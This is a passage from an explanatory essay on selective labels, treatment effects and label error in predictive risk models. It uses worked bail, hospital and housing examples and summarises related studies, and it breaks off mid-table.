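The selective labels here are the 120 rearrests and 380 non-rearrests on file. The other 500 people have no recorded outcome. The sign is the confounder, and selection bias arises because only one in ten released defendants has it, compared with half of all defendants.

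Missing outcomes alone would do little damage. If the judge had released 500 people by coin toss, about 200 of them would have been rearrested, and the model would have learned the right rate. If a clerk had recorded the sign, an analyst could also have corrected for the judge's choices. The analyst would count each released defendant with the sign ten times, because the judge released one in ten of them, and each of the others 1/0.9 times, because the judge released nine in ten. The 30 rearrests in the first group and 90 in the second would then give the correct total of 30 × 10 + 90/0.9 = 400. Statisticians call outcomes missing at random when, among people with the same recorded information, the chance that an outcome is missing does not depend on what it would have been.

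Weighting also requires the judge to have released at least a few people of every kind. If the judge had detained everyone with the sign, there would be no released person with it to count ten times. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is usually the case, because people every judge sees as an obvious risk never enter the labelled data.

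The error grows when missing outcomes are recorded as good ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies medical data in which patients with no diagnostic test are counted as healthy. A court that recorded its 500 detained defendants as "not rearrested" would estimate the risk of rearrest at 12%. Doctors may also test some groups of patients less than others, and a model trained on such records can amplify the difference.

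Routine monitoring would not reveal the mistake in the bail example. As long as the judge keeps releasing the same mix of people, 24% of those released are rearrested, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. The error appears only when the advice changes who is released. A court that trusted the 24% estimate and released all 1,000 defendants would expect 240 rearrests and get 400.

When a model makes the decision itself, as in some lending, it also determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a lender that observes repayment only from applicants who score above a cut-off. If the model wrongly scores a group of good borrowers below the cut-off, the lender will never get the repayment data from them that could reveal the error.

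### Scoring reliance on archived cases

Suppose a laboratory now uses the 500 released defendants as archived cases. Since 24% is below one half, the model's advice is always "will not be rearrested". That advice is right in 380 of the 500 archived cases (76%), but it would be right for 600 of all 1,000 defendants who come before the judge (60%).

A participant who always follows the advice therefore follows wrong advice in 24 of every 100 archived cases, but would in 40 of every 100 real ones. The usual over-reliance rate is the share of wrong-advice cases in which a person follows the advice, so for this participant it is 100% in both settings. The rate carries over here because someone who sees only the identical records has no reason to treat the cases differently.

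Judges treat them differently. Suppose participants watch a recording of each hearing, notice the sign, and follow the advice in 30% of cases with the sign and 90% of cases without it.

| | Archived cases | All defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 76% | 60% |
| Share of wrong-advice cases with the sign | 25% | 75% |
| Over-reliance (followed wrong advice) | 75% | 45% |
| Under-reliance (rejected right advice) | 13% | 30% |
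| Accuracy of someone who goes entirely by the sign | 78% | 70% |

The same behaviour produces an over-reliance rate of 75% in the laboratory and 45% in court. Most of the people about whom the advice is wrong have the sign, and the earlier judge kept nearly all of them out of the archive. The wrong advice that remains is mostly about people without the sign, and nobody could have been expected to resist it. A researcher looking at the laboratory figures would probably recommend making judges more suspicious of the tool. That could worsen under-reliance, which is more than twice as common in court as in the laboratory.

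The last row shows the value of having a human in the loop. Someone who predicts rearrest whenever the sign appears, and no rearrest otherwise, beats the advice by 2 percentage points on the archive and by 10 points among all defendants. The judge's private knowledge looks almost useless on the archive because an earlier judge has already used it.

### The same arithmetic with meals

The nutrition task can have the same structure. Suppose 1,000 meals look identical in photographs, and the task is to judge whether each contains more than 60 grams of carbohydrate. Half have a sweetened sauce that a person at the table can taste but a model cannot detect from the photograph. Sixty percent of the meals with the sauce exceed 60 grams, compared with 20% of those without it.

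A food laboratory has measured all 1,000 meals, and nobody's earlier judgement affected which meals it measured. The model correctly learns that 40% of meals are over 60 grams, so it always advises "not over 60 grams". That advice is right for 60% of the meals in the archive and 60% of the meals people go on to eat. A person who goes by the taste is right for 70% of the meals in both groups. The extra information improves the team's answers by ten percentage points, and an experiment on the archive measures that gain correctly.

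The warning sign would help today's judge just as much, but it is also what Guerdan and colleagues call a threat, because an earlier judge used it.

The ten-point gain depends on people continuing to look for the extra information. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a decision-maker who receives advice and then decides how much effort to put into finding out more. Advice can make the final decision worse by persuading the person that further checking isn't worth the effort when the advice isn't yet good enough to replace that checking. More informative advice does not necessarily solve this. If the diner stops tasting the sauce because the model sounds confident, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%.

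### Hiding facts from a house-price model

In an experiment with 664 American adults, people made good use of information that a model lacked. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*. It followed interviews with child maltreatment hotline workers, who had been unsure what information their screening tool used. The researchers asked about house prices instead because ordinary people know something about them.

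The researchers hid three of the eight facts about each house from the model: the quality of materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. This lowered its accuracy from 80.63% to 69.77%. Nearly all of the loss came from hiding the finish and the bathrooms, because the other facts already provided most of the information that the type of heating did.

Each participant practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then predicted 12 more without feedback. One group was not told that the model lacked three facts about each house. Another read this once at the start, and a third saw the three facts highlighted for every house.

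People's predictions were on average $17,841 closer to the true price than the model's. The advantage was $17,466 with no prompts, $15,560 with the single prompt and $20,226 with constant prompts, but neither kind of prompt significantly improved accuracy compared with no prompts. The single prompt increased the errors of people with less experience of browsing for homes. Constant prompts led experienced participants, many of whom had tended to dismiss the model, to combine its estimate with the hidden facts.

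Participants probably managed without prompts because the hidden facts were easy to use in this task. They had only eight facts to read, and four in five mentioned at least one of the hidden ones when asked how they had made their predictions. Every participant saw the model's estimate, so the experiment shows that people with advice beat this weakened model, but it did not test whether they beat people working alone.

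The practice rounds are the hardest part to reproduce in a court. Participants learned the true price of all 12 practice houses, including those where they had disagreed with the model, so they could work out how far to adjust its estimates. A judge who overrules a low risk score and detains someone never finds out whether that was right. Holstein and colleagues could hide three facts from the model without damaging the labels because those facts had not affected which prices were recorded.

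### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases according to which judge is on duty, and some judges release more people than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses those differences in a method called contraction. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, then removes those the model rates riskiest, as if they had been detained, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If the two judges received similar defendants, the analyst can compare the model's failures with the stricter judge's. The comparison uses only released defendants, whose outcomes are known, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what a detained defendant would have done.

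In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date, so failure to appear was the main outcome. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

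The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer, and their defendants' failures to appear were 9.9% lower. If the model had chosen which additional defendants to detain, the same 6.6-point increase in detention would have reduced failures by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by detaining only 2.8 percentage points more of the defendants. All of the model's extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the stricter judges' extra detainees came from that group.

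This comparison is valid only if cases are assigned to judges as if at random. Kleinberg and colleagues found no relation between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded characteristics within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The lenient judges must also be no better than the others at spotting danger that the records omit. Otherwise, some of the model's apparent advantage would come from their skill. The researchers tested this by training a model on the lenient judges' releases and using it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, which they would not have been if the lenient judges had been better at spotting such danger.

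Contraction can only evaluate detaining more people. To estimate what would happen if the model also released people whom judges had detained, Kleinberg and colleagues had to fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. By this estimate, the model could have reduced failures to appear by about 25% with no change in the number jailed, or jailed about 42% fewer people with no more failures. In the thousand-defendant example, this method would give the detained group a risk of 24% instead of 56%. The researchers therefore also tried the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have failed to appear. The gains shrank to roughly 14% and 19%, which are still substantial. However, all the simulations assume that judges follow the model completely, so they leave out reliance.

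The New York data also contain some evidence on whether judges' private information is useful. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the records, and then released defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. This model had no information about a defendant's manner or appearance, but it did much better than the judges. They conclude that what judges saw in court was mostly noise. If the warning sign in the example were noise, both groups would have a 40% risk, and so would the people released.

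That finding may not apply to every judge or institution. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, which means many others may not. Holstein and colleagues cite research on a child maltreatment hotline in which workers avoided some of the tool's errors by using other information. The labels are least trustworthy where people have information that the records lack, and a court or agency cannot tell from the labels alone whether that is the case.

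Other researchers have used differences between judges to estimate the missing outcomes themselves. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated the average risk of misconduct among Black and white defendants in New York, in effect by extending the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions rather than to differences in risk. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the use of such differences from evaluating models to training them.

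Many studies that compare judges also assume that a stricter judge is stricter with everyone, or at least on average with every type of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this assumption can fail, using invented judges who decide whether people were negligent. One judge finds 59% of people liable, including 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful. Another finds 51% liable, including 45% of the careful. The first judge is harsher overall but far gentler with careful people, so a study that ranked the two by their overall rates would draw the wrong conclusion about how a finding of liability affects careful people. Contraction, as Kleinberg and colleagues use it, does not require judges to agree on who is risky.

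### Treating agreement as an answer

Comparing judges doesn't help with people whom every judge detains. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using the decision itself as the label. If hotline workers would nearly all respond to a kind of call the same way, the model learns their response. For other calls, it learns from recorded outcomes.

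*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this on simulated data in which outcomes existed only for calls that a worker had referred for investigation. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse than it had with complete data. The combined approach did best in every simulation except those representing its known failure mode.

The method relies on experts agreeing because they are right. If they agree because they share a prejudice, the model would learn that prejudice as fact. The method also would not help with the thousand defendants, because their records are identical and the judge released exactly half of them, which leaves no agreement to learn from.

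### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An analyst can still limit the possibilities without assuming anything about the detained defendants. Police rearrested 120 of the people released, and would have rearrested between none and all of the 500 detained if they had been released. The overall risk must therefore be between 12% and 62%, and the accuracy of the advice between 38% and 88%. These ranges contain the true values, 40% and 60%, but are too wide to be of much use to a court.

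A second judge can narrow these bounds. Suppose a more lenient colleague hears the cases of 1,000 defendants from the same pool, and releases 350 of those with the sign and 450 of the others. Police rearrest 300 of these 800 people. Only 200 outcomes are now missing, so the risk lies between 30% and 50%. Random assignment makes the two judges' groups of defendants alike, so the narrower range also holds for the first judge's defendants. No one needs to record the sign or assume that the judges used it in the same way.

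Sensitivity analysis asks how different the detained would have to be to change a conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, have the analyst set limits on the gap in risk between selected and unselected people with the same records. In the example, half the defendants are detained, so each percentage point in that gap adds half a point to the overall risk:

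overall risk = 24% + gap/2

The advice "will not be rearrested" remains the better guess unless the gap exceeds 52 points. But if a court releases people only when their risk is below 30%, a gap of 12 points is enough to rule out release for these defendants. The actual gap is 32 points. The analyst cannot know that, but can ask people who work in the court whether a gap of 12 points is plausible.

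Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Among applicants who received loans, a standard credit score appeared more accurate for people with higher incomes. They calculated how large the hidden differences between funded and unfunded applicants would have to be for this disparity to disappear, and called that amount the breakdown level. Different assumptions also changed which applicants counted as high risk, and so who might get credit.

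Recent work has extended bounds to questions that regulators ask. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and that accuracy calculated from recorded outcomes alone may misstate how a system performs. They study whether another algorithm could be more accurate for two groups of people without widening the difference in how often each group receives a given decision. Sometimes such an algorithm exists whatever the missing outcomes are, and their method then constructs one. They can measure the best available trade-off exactly only if they assume that outcomes are missing at random. In their October 2026 draft, applications to real data were still in preparation.

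*Hidden Tails* (2026) derives similar limits for the average loss in the worst cases, which matters to a lender more worried about a few disastrous loans than about typical ones. It also ranks groups of unrecorded cases by how much uncertainty their outcomes would remove per unit of cost. The ranking is useful when an institution can buy the missing information, for instance by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject. A court can hardly release people it considers dangerous to get better data, but it can randomise which judges see the advice. Such a trial can estimate differences in error rates even though outcomes are missing.

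### Problems outside decision-dependent tasks

Guerdan and colleagues limit selective labels, selection bias and confounding to decision-dependent tasks, but they make a concession about non-random data that matters more than it may seem. Suppose the 1,000 meals come from an app whose users upload 10% of their meals with the sweetened sauce and 90% of the rest, because they would rather not log the sweet ones. The app then holds 500 meals, 24% of which are over the limit. A model trained on them makes the same mistake as the bail model.

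House price data has a milder version of the problem. Sale records cover only houses that sold, and an owner who turns down every offer may know something about the house that the listing omits. Medical researchers face the same problem when the patients in a study differ from those a hospital will treat. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes an upper bound on how much worse a model could perform in the wider population. In the paper's tests, the method worked better when it had information on more of the factors that had brought patients into the data, but it still did well with only one.

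Confounding can arise in a decision-independent task when people choose whether to consult the AI. Suppose 1,000 people judge meals, and advice raises everyone's accuracy by ten points. Without advice, the 500 novices are right 50% of the time and the 500 dietitians 80% of the time. If 450 novices and 50 dietitians choose to consult the AI, those who consult it are right 63% of the time and those who don't are right 77% of the time, so the advice appears to lower accuracy by 14 points. Assigning the advice by coin toss would give averages of 75% with advice and 65% without, which is the correct ten-point difference.

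There is little evidence on how real users and non-users differ. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with a tool that sometimes withheld its predictions. Withholding them had a bad effect on clinicians new to AI but not on experienced users. The paper warns that other characteristics associated with experience could explain the result. People also choose which cases to seek help with, and may not choose well. In two user studies in *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), teams could do better when a trained policy, rather than the person, decided when to show supporting information, though the advantage varied by task.

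This kind of confounding distorts estimates of how advice affects people, while Guerdan and colleagues write about how past decisions affect labels. Their claim about labels still holds in a weaker form. When the target is decision-independent, researchers can still collect the missing labels. For example, a researcher who doubts the app's records can measure the meals that users left out, whereas no one can find out what a defendant detained last year would have done on release.

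In a decision-dependent task, the distortion also grows with the skill of the people making the decisions. If the judge in the example had released defendants at random, the recorded risk would have matched the true risk of 40%. The judge instead detained most of the dangerous ones, so the recorded risk is 24%. If the judge had read the sign perfectly and released only the 500 defendants without it, the recorded risk would have been 20%.

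## When acting on a prediction changes what happens

Users of the meal app could skew a calorie model by choosing which meals to upload, but this did not change what was in the food. A doctor's choice of treatment, however, can change whether a patient lives, so a hospital's records show the effects of both disease and past treatment.

A decision's intervention effect is the change it makes to the outcome, Y(1) − Y(0). The effect is zero by definition for a decision-independent target, so Guerdan and colleagues can confine this source of error to decision-dependent tasks without the exceptions that selection bias required. A diner who learns that the rice contains 45 grams of carbohydrate may leave half of it, but that changes the carbohydrate eaten, which is a different target from the carbohydrate in the dish. Some decision-dependent targets, such as whether a tumour is present at a mammogram,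 also have no intervention effect.

### Patients who look safe because doctors treated them

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease, 200 of whom have a complication. Of patients with the complication, 50% die if untreated and 10% die if treated. Doctors knew this and treated all 200. They treated none of the other 800, of whom 12% died.

| | With the complication | Without it |
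|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Treated | 200 | 0 |
| Recorded deaths | 20 (10%) | 96 (12%) |
| Deaths if doctors had treated nobody | 100 (50%) | 96 (12%) |

A model trained on these records predicts a 10% risk of death for patients with the complication and 12% for the others, so it ranks patients with the complication as safer. If the hospital takes this as advice not to treat the next 200 patients with the complication, deaths among them rise from 20 to 100.

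The model's figures are accurate for the care that patients received. For any group of patients,

recorded risk = share treated × risk if treated + share untreated × risk if untreated

For patients with the complication, this is 1 × 10% + 0 × 50% = 10%. The 50% is multiplied by zero, so it would not show up however many patients the hospital added.

Unlike in the case of the defendants who muttered threats, the records here include the complication and every patient's outcome. The error arises because the records describe what happened to treated patients, while the doctor is asking about untreated ones.

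### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case from the mid-1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which reduced their death rate to below that of pneumonia patients in general. Treating them as outpatients because of the rule would have taken away the care that kept their death rate low.

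The most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each characteristic a visible weight. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers were sure that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to fix it, but could not tell what similar patterns remained. Pregnant women, for example, might also have looked safe because they received aggressive care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression over the networks for a planned clinical trial, since they could correct its weight on asthma by hand.

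Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients. It found the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it.

Whether the asthma pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the original model correct for actuarial use and said it needed repair before it guided treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

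### Predicting the outcome without the intervention

A counterfactual risk model estimates what would happen under one specified decision, usually doing nothing. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with the standard model, which estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among people with the same recorded information. Under three assumptions, the counterfactual model can estimate E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome if none of those people received the intervention, by learning only from people who did not receive it.

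The first, consistency, requires that the outcome recorded for an untreated person is that person's Y(0), unaffected by how anyone else was treated. The second, exchangeability, requires that values of Y(0) are missing at random among people with the same records. The third, positivity, requires that everyone had some chance of going untreated.

Positivity fails for the 200 patients with the complication because the hospital has no untreated case to learn from. Suppose a bed shortage had left 10 of them, chosen at random, without treatment. On average, 5 of those 10 would die, along with 19 of the 190 treated patients. The recorded risk would be 24 in 200, or 12%, no higher than for patients without the complication. The counterfactual model would use only the 10 untreated patients and estimate the risk at 50%. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to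 81%.

Coston and colleagues propose filtering out cases in which intervention was almost certain, because the decision-maker already knows what to do in those cases. This is reasonable as long as doctors keep treating those patients and nobody applies the model to them.

Exchangeability is harder to defend, and no data can test it. Coston and colleagues consider it plausible for a child maltreatment hotline, because the records contain most of the information workers use. But if workers also rely on how dangerous a family sounds on the phone, a counterfactual model will underestimate risk for the same reason the bail model did.

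The choice of test can change which model looks better. Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which 40% would end badly without intervention, but only 17% did so in the simulated records because many had received effective help. The standard model looked better than the counterfactual one when both were scored against the recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better when they were scored against the true outcomes without intervention, which are known in a simulation.

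Outside a simulation, they recommend a doubly robust estimate, which starts from predictions for everyone and corrects them using untreated cases. Suppose a model predicts that 80 of the 200 patients, or 40%, would die untreated. It predicts four deaths among the 10 untreated patients, but five occur. Each untreated patient represents 20 patients, so the one extra death adds 20 to the total, giving 100 deaths, or 50%. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the predictions or the estimated chances of treatment are right.

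Coston and colleagues then applied both kinds of model to more than 30,000 hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, predicting whether another call about the family would follow within six months. They could not use foster placement as the outcome, since the county observes it only after an investigation. The standard model again scored better on recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model scored better on the doubly robust estimate. They also checked the models against children whom social workers later placed outside the home. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, as the county did, the standard model would have missed nearly half of these children, and the counterfactual model 27%. This check assumes that social workers are good at recognising danger, but it does not rely on the doubly robust method.

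### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Like the forecasts in the tutoring scheme, a correct counterfactual model can look wrong once people act on it. Suppose the hospital now knows that patients with the complication have a 50% risk of dying without treatment. The model flags the next 200, doctors treat them all, and 20 die. A manager comparing predictions with results would find that the model had predicted 100 deaths, five times the actual number. The 180 survivors would look like false alarms, but if treatment harmed nobody, it saved 80 of them.

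A prediction is self-defeating when acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge, so that staff can try to prevent readmissions. Retraining on the new results can make matters worse. A standard model retrained on the 200 treated patients would return to an estimate of 10%, putting the hospital back where it started.

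*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) studies how to tell this effect from a real decline in a model's quality. Ignoring treatment can produce too many false alarms, partly because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risk. The paper shows that reliable monitoring is still possible under certain assumptions, including exchangeability. It also simulates how excessive trust in a model may delay the discovery of a real decline. If doctors treat every patient the model flags, they have no untreated patients to check its warnings against.

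Self-defeating predictions can also make a fair model look biased. In an example from Coston and colleagues, a model perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without tutoring. Every tutored pupil passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys whom the model correctly flagged then pass, so an audit would find more false alarms among boys than among girls.

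High accuracy also doesn't show that a warning system does any good, since an accurate warning saves no one if nobody can prevent the event. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that the benefit depends on the intervention that an alert triggers, which many developers fail to consider.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

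A pessimistic forecast can help bring about the outcome it predicts if it leads people to withhold help. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* gives an example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre that has been giving it to everyone decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model uses tumour growth rate to predict six-month survival, and correctly predicts lower survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the new policy withholds it from patients who would benefit.

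The harm can stay hidden, as in this invented example. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. Under the new policy, the number of survivors falls from 100 to 80. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because fewer of the patients it marked as having poor prospects now survive. Someone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the policy was working well.

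The paper proves that a rise or fall in AUC can indicate either benefit or harm, depending on the earlier treatment policy and on who receives treatment under the new one. The proof covers models that use one yes-or-no characteristic, in places that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| New policy treats | Earlier policy treated | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor outlook | No one | Harm | Benefit |
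| Patients with a poor outlook | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

This table doesn't cover the hospital with the 200 complicated cases, because its doctors treated one group and not the other. If its model led them to stop treating that group, the AUC would drop from 0.52 to 0.31. Monitoring would therefore reveal a problem, but only after patients had died.

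Calibration is no better as a safeguard. If a model is calibrated, then 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk, for example, have the outcome. The paper proves that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A model that is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed average outcomes in any group it distinguishes. The bank's performatively stable model does not contradict this, because it did not match the original data.

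The paper recommends tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes, and preferably randomising which caregivers can see the model. Such trials compare how patients fare with and without the model, so researchers do not need to know whether each prediction would have come true.

### Life support after cardiac arrest

Many patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest remain in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it because recovery seems unlikely, the patient usually dies. The death appears to confirm the prediction, although the patient might have recovered with continued care.

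Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one American centre. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with full treatment. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and unrecorded limits on their treatment may have contributed. Half of the withdrawals for poor outlook happened within 76 hours of the arrest. Among patients who regained consciousness and left hospital alive, a quarter took more than 91 hours to wake.

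Three or four specialists from a panel of 38 reviewed each of the 1,431 cases and independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if support had continued. In 36% of cases, all the reviewers put the chance below 1%. In 16%, all put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 48% they disagreed about whether it reached 1%. All reviewers gave a chance of at least 10% in only 18 cases. Elmer and colleagues chose 1% because clinicians in earlier research considered it relevant to decisions about care. They do not argue that it was wrong to withdraw support in individual cases, since families may reasonably stop treatment even when some chance remains.

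The reviewers' estimates cannot replace the missing outcomes. The reviewers knew that the patients had died, and had developed their judgement in a field where forecasts often go untested. When the researchers added 30 patients who had recovered and concealed that outcome, every estimate for those patients was above 25%. This suggests the reviewers recognised good prospects, but not that they could distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance.

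*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used these estimates to examine prediction models. Of the 2,497 patients in its data, 726 recovered, 342 did not, and it is unknown whether the other 1,429 would have recovered with continued treatment. Researchers have often counted such patients as not recovering, but a model trained that way mostly learns when doctors stopped treatment in the past.

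Shen and colleagues compared a neural network trained only on known outcomes with one also trained to match the specialists' estimates. The two ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For patients whose outcomes were unknown, the first network's estimates differed from the specialists' by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because they were higher, while the second network's differed by 5 points. The second network came close to the specialists by predicting a low chance of recovery for nearly everyone, including people who had recovered. Its average squared error on known outcomes was 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by predicting a 50% chance for everyone, and the first network's was 0.116.

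Neither network is clearly right about the patients whose outcomes are unknown. The first learned from patients whose care continued and who probably had better prospects, and the second may reproduce the specialists' pessimism. But families would get very different advice from the two, and an AUC calculated from known outcomes would not reveal the difference.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

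Raji and colleagues compare two rules for allocating help, which become two ways of ranking people when help is scarce. If Y = 1 is a bad outcome, such as a return to homelessness, one rule ranks people by baseline risk, E[Y(0) | X], and the other by expected benefit, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. The rankings match if help removes the same share of everyone's risk. Suppose, however, that a housing programme has 100 places and two groups of 100 applicants.

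| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless again without a place | 80 | 50 |
| Homeless again with a place | 70 | 20 |
| People whom the places would keep housed | 10 | 30 |

Ranking by risk gives the places to group A and leaves 120 people homeless in total, while ranking by benefit gives them to group B and leaves 100 homeless.

The case for ranking by benefit is that it keeps 20 more people housed, and that a person from group B who becomes homeless is no better off than one from group A who does. The case for ranking by risk is that the people with the worst prospects have the strongest claim to help. They may also have other hardships, such as illness, that a count of homelessness leaves out. In this example, choosing group A requires valuing each person kept housed there more than three times as much as one in group B. Raji and colleagues add that if a programme does little for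 those at greatest risk, the organisation may need to offer them more intensive help instead of only changing who gets a place.

In real programmes too, people's risk can be a poor guide to how much an intervention would help them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses an American scheme that required people likely to remain on unemployment benefits longest to attend training and employment services. A study found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release appeared to reduce missed court dates more for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others at the same level of risk. If those estimates are right, ranking defendants by expected benefit would favour white defendants for supervision instead of jail, which the county might reject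 as unfair.

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) compared ranking people by risk with ranking them by expected benefit, using data from five randomised trials, including cash grants in India, job training and smaller school classes. People at higher risk benefited more on average in most of the trials, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained. When they simulated accurate estimates of benefit by letting the model see part of the outcomes in advance, ranking by benefit did substantially better. It usually did so even when they gave extra weight to helping people at high risk, or deliberately biased the estimates.

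An organisation has to estimate benefit in advance, and most of the trials had too little information to do this accurately for individuals. Baseline risk is easier to estimate because it requires data only on people who received no help. Ranking by risk can therefore make sense for an organisation that wants to rank by benefit but lacks the data, as well as for one that puts the worst-off first on principle.

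### Scoring reliance when treatment changed the label

Suppose a laboratory uses the 200 treated patients as archived cases. The model advises that each will survive without treatment, and the experimenter marks the advice as right if the patient lived. By that standard, the advice is right for 180 patients. But 100 of the 200 would have died untreated, so if treatment harmed nobody, 80 of the 180 survived only because they received it. A participant who rejects the advice for those 80 has recognised the danger, but the experimenter counts each rejection as under-reliance.

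| | Follows the advice every time | Refuses it every time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against recorded outcomes | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy against outcomes without treatment | 50% | 50% |
| Deaths if the same choices decided treatment | 100 | 20 |

An interface that led people to refuse this advice more often would look harmful in the experiment but save lives in the hospital. Replacing the recorded outcome with Y(0), the outcome without treatment, corrects how the prediction is scored, but the two participants then get the same score. To see that refusing is the better policy, the experimenter also needs to know the outcomes with treatment and have some idea of the treatment's burdens.

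Once a tool is in use, the doctor's response can determine whether the advice is counted as correct. A doctor who withdraws life support because of a pessimistic forecast will almost always appear to have followed correct advice, since the patient dies. A doctor who acts on a warning and saves the patient appears to have followed incorrect advice, so the decision is scored as over-reliance. In both cases the score depends on what the doctor did after accepting the advice, so it cannot show whether accepting it was wise.

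Archived bail cases are less exposed to this problem because every defendant with a recorded outcome was released. But judges can attach conditions to release, such as supervision or attendance at support services. If judges ordered supervision for the defendants who worried them most, and supervision worked, those defendants will look safer in the archive than they would have been without it.

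## Labels that miss what the decision-maker cares about

A defendant can look safer in the records because supervision prevented an offence or because the police never found out about one that happened. The second case is an example of outcome measurement error, the gap between label and target, which remains even when every case has a recorded label.

### Three forms of measurement error

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three forms of label error. Uniform error is random noise. If a food database lists some dishes at 5 grams of carbohydrate too many and equally many at 5 grams too few, its average is still right, and so are the average predictions of a model trained on it. Class-dependent error is more common for one true outcome than for the other, as when police miss many offences but rarely arrest people who have committed none. Feature-dependent error varies with the characteristics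 of the case, and is also called group-dependent error when it varies with a characteristic such as race or gender.

Suppose courts in two districts each release 1,000 people with identical records, and 700 in each district reoffend. The table shows how many rearrests would be recorded.

| Error | Cause | East | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Police arrest every reoffender and nobody else | 700 | 700 |
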